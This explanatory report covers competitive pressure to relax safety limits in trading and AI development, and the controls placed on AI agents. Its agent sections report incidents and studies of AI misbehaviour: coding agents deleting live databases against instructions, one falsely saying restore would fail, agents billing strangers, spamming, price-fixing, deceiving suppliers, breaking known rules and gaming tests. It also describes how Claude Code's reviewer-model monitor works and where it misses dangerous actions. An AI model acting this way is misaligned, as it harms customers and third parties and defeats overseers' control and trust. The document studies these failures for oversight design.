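Rostin Behnam cast the only vote against the principles. He asked whether they were more than "a box to check", since the CFTC believed exchanges already did most of what the principles required. Behnam pointed to the autumn of 2019, when the data from trading in one interest-rate future reportedly grew tenfold. The exchange responded by raising penalties and cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam thought compulsory message limits could have prevented the problem, but the episode also supports Tarbert's view that exchanges can correct such problems themselves.

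Critics outside the CFTC doubted that an exchange's interests match the public's. IATP, an American policy institute that works on farming and trade, added that the CFTC would have no way to verify compliance until after a disruption. The CFTC replied that it could enforce broad principles, and cited a 2019 case in which it had penalised a clearing house for breaking such principles. Berkovitz (2020), who had voted against withdrawing the detailed proposal, called the result "an incremental step" in *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding Risk Principles for Electronic Trading*.

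The principles may work better for futures than they would for shares. A futures contract usually trades only on the exchange that created it, so an exchange that adds a slow check will lose few traders. A share trades on many exchanges, and traders can send their orders to a faster one.

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

A firm may also relax a limit to keep a client who could go elsewhere. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, could not pay what it owed. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), commissioned by the bank's board, describes how staff let Archegos exceed its limits for most of a year.

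Archegos traded largely through swaps, contracts in which a bank passes on the gains and losses on shares to a client who doesn't own them. The client pays a deposit, called margin, to cover possible losses. In 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse to reduce its margin, which averaged 20 percent, and said that another bank charged less. Credit Suisse agreed to 7.5 percent. On $1 billion of shares, the deposit would then cover a loss of $75 million instead of $200 million. The deposit also stayed the same in dollars when share prices rose, so if the shares doubled in value, it would cover a fall of less than 4 percent.

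Credit Suisse kept the right to demand more margin, but its staff did not use it even when Archegos passed the agreed thresholds. The investigators concluded that the business side was afraid of alienating the client.

The bank also had two limits on how much it might lose if Archegos failed. One applied to an estimate that left out the most extreme 5 percent of cases, and the other to the loss in a simulated market crash:

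| Date in 2020 | Measure | Limit | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Estimated exposure | $20 million | More than $200 million |
| 22 July | Loss in a severe crash | $250 million | $828 million |
| August | Estimated exposure | $20 million | Almost $530 million |
| 1 September | Loss in a "Bad Week" | $250 million | Almost $500 million |

The last row uses a different test because the business side had persuaded the risk managers to replace the severe crash scenario with a milder one, which Archegos still failed. Early in 2021 the bank raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million.

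In February 2021 Credit Suisse's risk managers suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion. The business side objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and the bank settled for $500 million. Staff then calculated that applying the existing margin rules for Archegos's ordinary share trading to its swaps would require a further $3 billion. The head of the unit responsible for managing this risk, who had previously handled sales to Archegos, asked for a more lenient version. Archegos ignored the resulting proposal. Between 11 and 19 March Credit Suisse paid out $2.4 billion of excess margin at Archegos's request, and a week later Archegos defaulted.

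Competition was not the only cause. The investigators also blamed inexperienced staff and poor management, and the risk managers had stopped trusting the exposure estimate after the bank changed how it was calculated. Still, the case weakens the argument that a firm's own losses are enough incentive. Credit Suisse bore the loss itself and had figures showing the risk. A year earlier, it had lost $214 million on another client that had brought in only $6.9 million in total. In the game, a firm is assumed to weigh its expected loss correctly. But the staff who dealt with Archegos could see the income they would immediately lose, and may have thought a default unlikely.

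Credit Suisse also relied partly on Archegos's account of what other banks charged. When terms are private, a client can tell each bank that its rivals are more generous, and the bank cannot easily check.

### Safety promises between AI developers

The largest AI developers have published frameworks that set out which safeguards a model needs if it has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons. These frameworks began as voluntary commitments, and a developer that delays a model to add safeguards may lose customers to one that does not.

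The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, though they could still come close to that level.

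The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do little good unless everyone adopts them. It adds that the company's own adoption may depend on what others do.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's first policy set out the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if it could not meet them. Anthropic replaced it with a less strict policy in February (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited the lack of effective regulation.

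TIME reported that Anthropic promised in the new policy to match or exceed competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors and lists recommendations for the whole industry separately from the company's own plans.

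All three companies have therefore made at least some safeguards depend on what their rivals do. In the game, a promise to keep the check as long as the other firm does can lead both firms to keep it. This kind of promise works less well with many developers, because one that never made it can give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards. A promise to slow down only when ahead is also hard to apply in a close race, because each company may believe another is leading.

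thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, argues that Anthropic has given up hard commitments and will now decide case by case whether its own arguments for releasing a model are good enough. The writer nevertheless prefers an open change to a broken promise. Anthropic's explanation fits the game closely, but competition is also a convenient reason for any company to give when it drops a costly promise, so its statements alone cannot establish how much rivals mattered.

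### What the law requires of every developer

Laws now impose some duties on all large developers, and a bill in Congress would add another:

| Law or bill | Main duties | Who chooses the safety limits |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties; report incidents within 72 hours | The developer |
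| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models, since August 2025 | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, protect models from theft, report incidents | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision |
| The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 | Take part in a federal testing program before deploying an advanced model | The developer, with government tests of the model |

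The two state laws require developers to keep their promises but let them choose what to promise. If a developer's framework allows it to relax safeguards when rivals do, it can do so without breaking California's law. It can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Penalties for broken promises may encourage developers to make vaguer ones, because a strict framework can be violated in more ways than a loose one.

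The size of the penalty matters too. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. If delaying a model by a month would cost a company $100 million in sales, a $1 million fine would hardly affect its decision, although bad publicity might. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

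Even so, published frameworks and incident reports help developers see what their rivals are doing. The trading firms in the game lacked this visibility, and it makes a conditional promise more credible.

### The case against shared limits

A shared limit can be too loose to change what most firms do. Brian Quintenz, a CFTC commissioner who supported the 2020 principles, said they merely put existing practice into law. Such a rule affects only firms that fall below the usual standard. The rule may still be worthwhile, since one firm's runaway algorithm can disrupt a whole market, but it does not make the other firms more careful.

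Tarbert's objection that detailed rules go out of date is serious. Broad principles last longer, but they let firms choose their own numbers, and Merrill Lynch chose limits so high that they rarely blocked anything. One way around this is to write the limit as a formula. The CFTC caps futures holdings at up to 25 percent of the deliverable supply, and that formula can stay the same while the supply changes, as long as someone keeps measuring the supply. This is harder for AI because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

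Established firms also help write the rules. FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) says the replacement for Reg AT was based on "extensive discussions" with its members and other market participants. Regulators need that expertise, but firms can use their influence to weaken a rule or to add costs that only large companies can afford. Lawmakers can exempt small firms, as California does by reserving its main duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. An exemption protects newcomers but lets them skip the check, and revenue is a poor guide to danger if a small company can build a powerful model.

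Finally, firms may move to avoid limits. The Chicago Fed warned in 2010 that limits in one jurisdiction might drive fast traders to another with weaker controls. Regulators can reduce this risk by applying limits to everyone who uses a market, wherever they are based. A trader in London or Singapore who wants to buy on a US exchange still has to go through a broker's checks, and the EU's AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. A firm will accept such a limit if access to the market is worth more than the delay. But a country cannot use access to its market to control a model that a company keeps for its own use abroad, or to stop criminals elsewhere from using one against its citizens. For those cases, governments would have to agree on limits with each other, and they face much the same pressure as firms to drop limits when rivals are faster.

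## What limits and records are placed on AI agents now?

The companies that build and use AI agents set most of the agents' limits. They can tell an agent not to do something, or they can make the action impossible.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes training and instructions, which shape what an agent tends to do, from the agent's environment, which determines what it can do. For example, the instruction "do not delete any files" works only if the model follows it, but the operating system enforces read-only access to a folder even if the model tries to change a file.

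| Control | How it works | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment, or sandbox | The agent can open only certain folders and has little or no internet access | The operating system or a virtual machine |
| Allowlist | The agent can use only named tools and websites | The program that runs the agent, or a proxy that carries its internet traffic |
| Scoped credential | A password or token works only for certain actions, often for a short time | The service that receives the request |
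| Spending or rate cap | The agent can spend only so much, or send only so many requests a minute | The card issuer or the service |
| Approval step | The agent waits for a person before an action that nobody can undo | The program that runs the agent |
| Action log | A separate program records each action and its result | The program that runs the agent, or the proxy |
| Rollback | A service keeps old versions or delays deletions, so that someone can restore the data | The storage service |
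| Instruction | The prompt tells the agent what to avoid | Nothing outside the model |

### How the outside limits work

A sandbox has to restrict both files and internet access, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains. An agent that can read private files and reach any website could send those files anywhere.

In the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the real password for a user's code repository stays outside the sandbox, so the agent cannot leak it. The agent holds a limited substitute. When it tries to save its work, a program outside the sandbox attaches the real password only after checking the substitute and the destination.

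Some sandboxes restrict only part of what an AI agent does. According to Anthropic's documentation, one of Claude Code's sandboxes covers only the commands that the agent runs in a terminal, while its file tools and connections to other services run outside it. Even in a sandbox, an agent with any internet access can leak any data it can read.

Isolation can also make supervision harder. Anthropic's agent for office work, Claude Cowork, runs its code inside a virtual machine, and customers found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the machine. Anthropic lets administrators export the event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

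Different systems enforce these controls, so people can easily lose track of what an agent may do overall. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing all the limits into one specification, called a "behavioral envelope". Software outside the agent would enforce it, produce audit records and pause at set points for a person. They have built a prototype of selected parts.

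### One purchase, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to buy 20 desk chairs. The manager lets it visit only three suppliers' websites and gives it a virtual card with a total limit of $5,000. Any order above $1,000 needs the manager's approval. The prompt also asks for comfortable chairs, but no software enforces that request.

| What the agent tries to do | Result | What decides it |
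|---|---|---|
| Compare chairs at the three suppliers | Goes ahead | The proxy finds the sites on the allowlist |
| Open a discount site it found in a review | Blocked | The proxy does not find the site on the list |
| Search the company's files for another payment card | Blocked | The sandbox leaves those folders out |
| Order 20 chairs at $210 each | Waits for approval | The total, $4,200, is above $1,000 |
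| Pay for the chairs after the manager agrees | Goes ahead | The card issuer finds the total within $5,000 |
| Add a warranty for $900 | Blocked | The card total would reach $5,100 |

The log records all six steps, including the blocked ones. The warranty costs less than $1,000, so the agent does not have to ask about it, and only the cap on the total stops the purchase.

The manager's approval should cover one exact order. If the price rises to $230 a chair before the agent pays, the order no longer matches the one approved, and the program should request approval again.

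These limits still leave a gap. The agent could place five orders for four chairs each, perhaps because a supplier ships them in fours. Each order would cost $840, so the agent would spend the whole $4,200 without asking anyone. Applying the threshold to the running total would fix this, because the second order would bring the total to $1,680 and would need approval.

An agent's spending is easy to total, but the combined effect of its other actions is harder to measure. An agent might tell a supplier the office's address in one message, its opening hours in another and the dates of the staff holiday in a third. Each message is harmless alone, but a burglar could use all three to work out when the office will be empty. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies limiting the combined effect of permitted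 steps as one of the main unsolved problems. It also calls for every consequential action to be traceable to a person, within what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. Few documented systems reliably meet all three requirements.

The chairs may also turn out to be uncomfortable, which no limit would prevent. The manager would have to find out afterwards and return them, so a rule that the agent may buy only returnable goods would help more here than a tighter spending cap.

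### Why developers stopped asking about every step

Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97 percent.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a careful user will approve 97 of every 100 requests if 97 are harmless. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent proposed.

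In an experiment, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users might do better, because they work on their own projects and have more to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful.

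By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had already written a rule that let some commands run without asking for permission. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks turned off.

Developers have tried two main ways to make agents ask for approval less often. One is to isolate the agent in a sandbox, where it can work freely. Anthropic reports that this cut the number of requests by 84 percent. People might pay more attention to the requests that remain, although most testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

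The other way, which Anthropic calls auto mode, is to have a second AI model review the actions. The agent can read files and edit the user's project without review. Everything else goes to the reviewing model, which first makes a quick decision and then looks more carefully at anything it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking a person.

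Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. It did slightly worse in an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. Anthropic reports that it missed 17 percent of these, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

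In the test, reducing needless interruptions also meant missing more real cases. The quick check alone missed about 7 percent of real cases and wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. Adding the careful check cut wrong blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

Auto mode is therefore closer to a human approver than to a hard limit. It doesn't get tired, but it is sometimes wrong. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

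In real use, 6.3 percent of the manual-approval sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of the flagged sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may choose differently for riskier work. A model also graded the harm, and Anthropic produced nearly all of these figures, which are favourable to a product it sells.

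### Keeping approval for what nobody can undo

A third option is for an agent to ask a person only about actions that cannot be reversed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by its customers' agents and classed 0.8 percent as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would ask a person 4 times in every 500 actions.

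This works only if someone can tell which actions are irreversible. In the study, a model classified the actions, often without information about the rest of the customer's system. The same command may be reversible on one service and permanent on another.

Experienced users of Claude Code have moved towards live supervision of their own accord. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they are still paying attention, which may be right, but the figures don't measure how many harmful actions they noticed in time.

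### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, even though the project was under a freeze on all changes, Fortune (2025) reported. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page adds that the agent had repeatedly been told not to change anything.

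The freeze did not block the command. No limit separated the development database, where an agent can safely make mistakes, from the one the business depended on. Replit added that separation afterwards, along with a mode in which the agent can only plan.

The agent had told Lemkin that restoring the old version would not work, but he tried it and got the data back. If he had relied on the agent's account, he might have treated the loss as permanent.

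The second case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that an agent was doing a routine task in a test environment. The agent was from the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway hosted PocketOS's data. According to Railway's account of the incident, written by Abdelwahab, the agent found an access token on the user's computer and used it to send Railway a request to delete the storage volume holding the live database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, wrote that this single request took nine seconds and also deleted the backups on the volume.

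At least three limits were missing:

- The token lasted a long time and worked for the whole account, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains. If it had covered only the test environment, Railway's system would have refused the request.
- Railway's website delayed deletions for 48 hours, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once, Tom's Hardware reports.
- One request could delete both the data and its backups, so they failed together, like the three alarms at Buncefield that relied on one gauge.

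OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports significant data loss, but Abdelwahab says that Railway, the host, recovered everything. The recovery depended on Railway because PocketOS had no way to reverse the deletion itself. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the incident still caused a 30-hour outage.

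Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to requests from programs as well. This is a good limit because no one has to know whether the request came from an agent, a faulty script or a tired employee for it to work.

The PocketOS agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is fair evidence that written rules were not enough, but poor evidence of why the agent broke them, because a model can generate a plausible but false explanation.

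Failures like these become public when they hurt a customer, but companies also see failures that don't. Anthropic's internal log includes an agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that tried to alter a live database. Anthropic also describes a long session in which auto mode blocked an agent's queued deletions, which would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The company chose which successes to publish, and there is no public count of the errors that limits stop, either for AI agents or for trading.

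### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires records and human oversight only for systems that it classes as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places agents that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness in this class. The agent that buys office chairs would normally fall outside it, as would most coding agents.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace how it worked and spot risks. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. How much oversight the system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

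Article 14 requires that someone can intervene while the system is in use, but it does not generally require a person to approve each action. Limits and a monthly audit would therefore probably not comply without a means of stopping the system. A recruitment agent could plausibly comply if it had enforced limits, a working means of stopping it, a trained person with the authority to do so, and regular review of its logs. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

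Companies have had little official help in applying these articles to agents. Nannini and colleagues found that by early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents and most technical standards for the Act were still drafts. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes over time in ways nobody can trace.

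The start date has also been in doubt. The Act set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay was still a proposal when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026.

### The Singapore principles

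After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a consensus on priorities for AI safety research, which came with ten principles for managing agents. The principles include giving each agent an identity that others can trace, a log that nobody can secretly alter, an override that it cannot disable, and only the access that its current task needs. They reserve human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual.

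None of this is law, but authorities in several countries already give similar advice about restricting access. There is less agreement on how to control many agents that work together.

The principles also make the developer of an agent responsible for building the permission checks, the company that uses it for deciding what it may do, and the cloud provider for supplying the isolated environment. In the PocketOS case, one company supplied the model, another the agent and a third the hosting, while the customer's computer held the token. The agent's supplier, the hosting company and the customer could each have added a limit that prevented the loss.

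### Agents that trade or pay

An AI agent that trades US shares through a broker is already subject to hard limits outside the model, because the Market Access Rule applies to every order, whether a person or software produced it. The rule does not cover whether the trade is what the client wanted.

Research on such agents is growing. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) counts 80 studies that tested trading systems of this kind on past data, in simulations or in live markets. But regulators have produced more discussion than rules. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI*, written with the research initiative C:\>DIR, asks whether firms control the outcomes they intend as well as the actions they permit. It states that it creates no supervisory requirements.

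The distinction is useful for payments. A company might let an agent do routine tasks such as updating suppliers' bank details and paying invoices of up to $10,000. If a forged email leads the agent to change a supplier's account number, its next payment to that supplier goes to a thief, even though the agent was allowed to take both actions. The company could prevent this by having its bank hold payments to any recently changed account until an employee has phoned the supplier.

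## Can limits be written in advance for open-ended tasks?

A company can have its bank hold payments to a recently changed account because people know about that kind of fraud. But it cannot write such a rule for every harm an agent might do while trying to "grow the business", because nobody knows beforehand what steps the agent will take, and many of the possible harms affect things that nobody measures, such as a supplier's trust.

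### What the instruction leaves out

In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The prompt, published in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, made the model the owner of a vending machine and gave it the task to "generate profits from it" by stocking popular products. The model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. That rule sets a clear limit on the balance, but it doesn't cover what a sensible owner would refuse to stock or give away. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that a later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

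An instruction like this is an incomplete contract, because it leaves most cases open. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued in 2018 that AI designers face the same problem as people who write contracts. Employment contracts have gaps too, but law and culture fill many of them with implied terms. A shop manager told to raise profits knows that this does not include billing strangers. A manager who is unsure can ask the owner, and one who cheats may lose the job. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* links incomplete contracts to the side effects that arise when AI designers leave out something that seemed irrelevant.

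Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment with few such terms. Each of seven agents got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. An agent running Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its service providers blocked them. The block stopped the emails, but the agent switched to sending invoices, which nobody had blocked, and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Another agent collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them. The seven agents made only about $360 of real-world payments between them, so a spending cap would not have stopped the emails or the invoices.

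Simulations have produced other unlisted harms. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. Three months later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that three newer models did not collude, but all deceived their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, for instance, kept goods it had not paid for. A list of forbidden acts based on the earlier results would have included price-fixing but might easily have omitted keeping unpaid goods.

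The simulation also rewards some harms directly, because every refund a model avoids raises its score. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. In at least one earlier version of the test, models were instructed to do whatever it took to maximise the balance, which a model could reasonably read as encouragement to be ruthless.

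A company's written policies might cover cases that limits set in advance miss, as they do for employees. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 openly available models and 97 tasks at seven fictional organisations. In each task, the agent could reach its goal only by breaking a rule, such as one requiring two signatures on a payment. No approver was available, so an agent that followed the rule had to stop and report back.

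| Where the rule appeared | Agents broke it | Agents broke it when told to keep going |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% of runs | 8.5% of runs |
| Only in an internal document | 32.2% of runs | 43.6% of runs |

When agents told to keep going broke a rule in a document, they had already seen the rule in 98.3 percent of cases. In 87 of a sample of 98 violations, the agent had first written the rule down in its reasoning. The most common reason agents gave for going ahead was the user's goal. They therefore seem to know many of the implied terms but give them too little weight. Training may correct this, because the models differed widely. When the rule was in a document and the agent was told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke it in 1 percent of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 90 percent.

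### Permitted steps that add up

Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $500 per purchase, and the agent decides that the company needs $1,800 of camera equipment. The company tightens the limit each time it finds a gap:

| Limit | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per purchase | Places four orders of $450 | All four pass |
| $1,000 in total per month | Places the same orders | The third is blocked, because it would bring the total to $1,350 |
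| $1,000 in total per month | Rents a studio for two years, free for three months and then $900 a month | Passes, because the agent pays nothing today |
| $1,000 in total commitments | Tries to sign the same lease | Blocked, because the company would owe $18,900 |
| $1,000 in total commitments | Promises to buy only from one supplier for two years, in return for free samples | Passes, because the promise has no price |

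The agent need not be trying to evade anything. It might take the lease because three free months look like a bargain.

With each repair, the limit measures something closer to what the company cares about, but no limit on amounts of money would block the exclusive deal. The company could forbid the agent to sign any contract, but then the agent couldn't accept a website's terms of service, which it needs to do for most online purchases.

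### Meeting the letter of the goal

An agent can also do what the instruction literally requires without doing what the person wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the agent exploits how its work is scored. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. The model read the program that would check its answers, saw that it tested only their format, and invented a summary of the missing article.

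*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave nine agents ten kinds of task that called for honest work. Most had a clue that led to a way to cheat. In one, the agent had to design a protein so that a manager could assess the agent's ability, and an old log showed where a colleague had saved some designs. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at them, then opened the file in its next action. Average cheating rates ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7.

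These rates probably overstate how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because some of the tasks had no honest way to pass. In a jigsaw task, the checking program rejected the true number of pieces and accepted only a false number hidden in the files. Cheating also depends on how the task is worded. In a separate chess test, replacing a request to beat the best chess programs with one to play "other players" cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating from 90 to 15 percent of 20 games. The rates could also miss some cheating, because the test counts only the kinds its designers thought of.

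Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt reduced the average score for all four agents tested:

| Agent | Original prompt | With "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 59% |

An explicit prohibition is therefore well worth writing, even though nothing enforces it.

Software tests are a common way to state a goal precisely. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programs to write, with visible tests of each feature and hidden tests that combined the features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. On programs under 10,000 lines, the hidden pass rate was at most 21 percentage points lower than the visible one. On programs over 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to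 the tests. Some of the gap must come from honest failures to make features work together, so it overstates deliberate gaming. But either way, a developer who relies on the visible tests will overestimate how well the program works, especially when it is too long to read.

Performance targets can have a similar effect. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that 12 models under pressure to meet targets broke ethical, legal or safety constraints at rates from 0 to 62.8 percent. Most had rates of at least 25 percent.

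It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after trial-and-error training in reasoning, and found that it raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent. Older models also cheated less on CheatBench. But stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench, and developers can reduce cheating from one model to the next. On the nine CheatBench categories that involve tools, Claude Opus 5 cheated 49 percent of the time and its successor, Opus 5.5, about 11 percent.

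### Permitting only what is listed

A list of permitted actions can prevent harms that nobody foresaw, because the system blocks every action that is not on it. If the Qwen agent had been able to send invoices only for orders that customers had placed, it could not have billed strangers.

The cost is that the agent stops whenever it needs something unlisted. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the list covers 90 percent of the steps that agents usually need. If the gaps fall at random, the chance of finishing without asking anyone is:

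0.9²⁰ = 12%

A list that covers 99 percent raises this to 82 percent. In an open-ended task, the missing steps may also be the most valuable, since an agent that finds an unforeseen opportunity will probably need an action that isn't on the list. Adding a broad tool such as email or a web browser to the list gives the agent more freedom, but the list then excludes very little.

### Limiting resources and irreversible actions

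Another approach is to limit quantities on which many harms depend, as a high-level switch limits the fuel in a petrol tank. Spam, for example, requires an agent to contact many people. The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs experiment sent 2,797 spam emails. If each could have written to only 20 new people a day, they could have reached at most 420 people in three days. The limit does not depend on what the messages contain, but it would also slow down a business with 100 genuine customers to contact.

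A fixed budget limits what the owner can lose by spending. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models start real businesses and compete to make a profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and ran for 77 hours under rules that included no cold outreach and easy refunds. All 15 lost money, including one that sold funeral programs and lost $503. A budget protects outsiders much less. The Qwen agent billed strangers for about 40 times the $300 it had been given.

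The system can require approval for actions that nobody can undo, or delay them. It might hold outgoing emails for an hour, or let the agent buy only goods the company can return. These limits protect against mistakes of any kind, provided someone checks in time. If a shop accepts returns for 30 days and reviewers read the records every two months, about half of the purchases will be too old to return when they are reviewed.

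Few of the agent actions that Anthropic studied were irreversible, so having a person approve each irreversible one may take little effort in coding. It would take far more in sales or negotiation, where much of the work is making promises and telling people things. An agent can also respect strict limits by doing very little. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Andon Labs' contest with an average loss of $89 per business and no sales. Faisal reports that it spent little on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service.

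### Rules for whole sequences

An agent that chooses among 20 tools at each of 10 steps has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, possible sequences of choices, too many for anyone to sort by hand into safe and unsafe. A practical rule instead tracks a small amount of information about the past, such as the running total in the camera example.

A limit can also depend on what the agent has already done. Suppose an agent may read customer files and send emails. Once it opens a customer's file, the system could block all emails to addresses outside the company. This prevents a leak no matter how many harmless steps the agent takes in between. But it also stops the agent from emailing a customer an answer after opening that customer's file. The company can make an exception for the address in the file, although the rule then protects the customer only if that address is correct.

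The record of events has to track where the data goes. If the agent copies the file into its notes and a second agent reads them, a rule that covers only the first agent's emails will not detect the leak.

### Freedom that grows with the record

A company can start an agent with tight limits and loosen them as it behaves well. If reviewers check n actions and find nothing wrong, the rate of bad actions is probably below 3/n. Suppose the company will accept an average loss of $5 per action, and a bad action could lose the whole amount the agent may spend. The spending limit, L, should then satisfy:

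(3/n) × L = $5, so L = 5n/3

After 300 clean actions the limit would be $500, and after 3,000 it would be $5,000. This keeps early mistakes small, but the company has to pay for a lot of review before the agent can do anything important.

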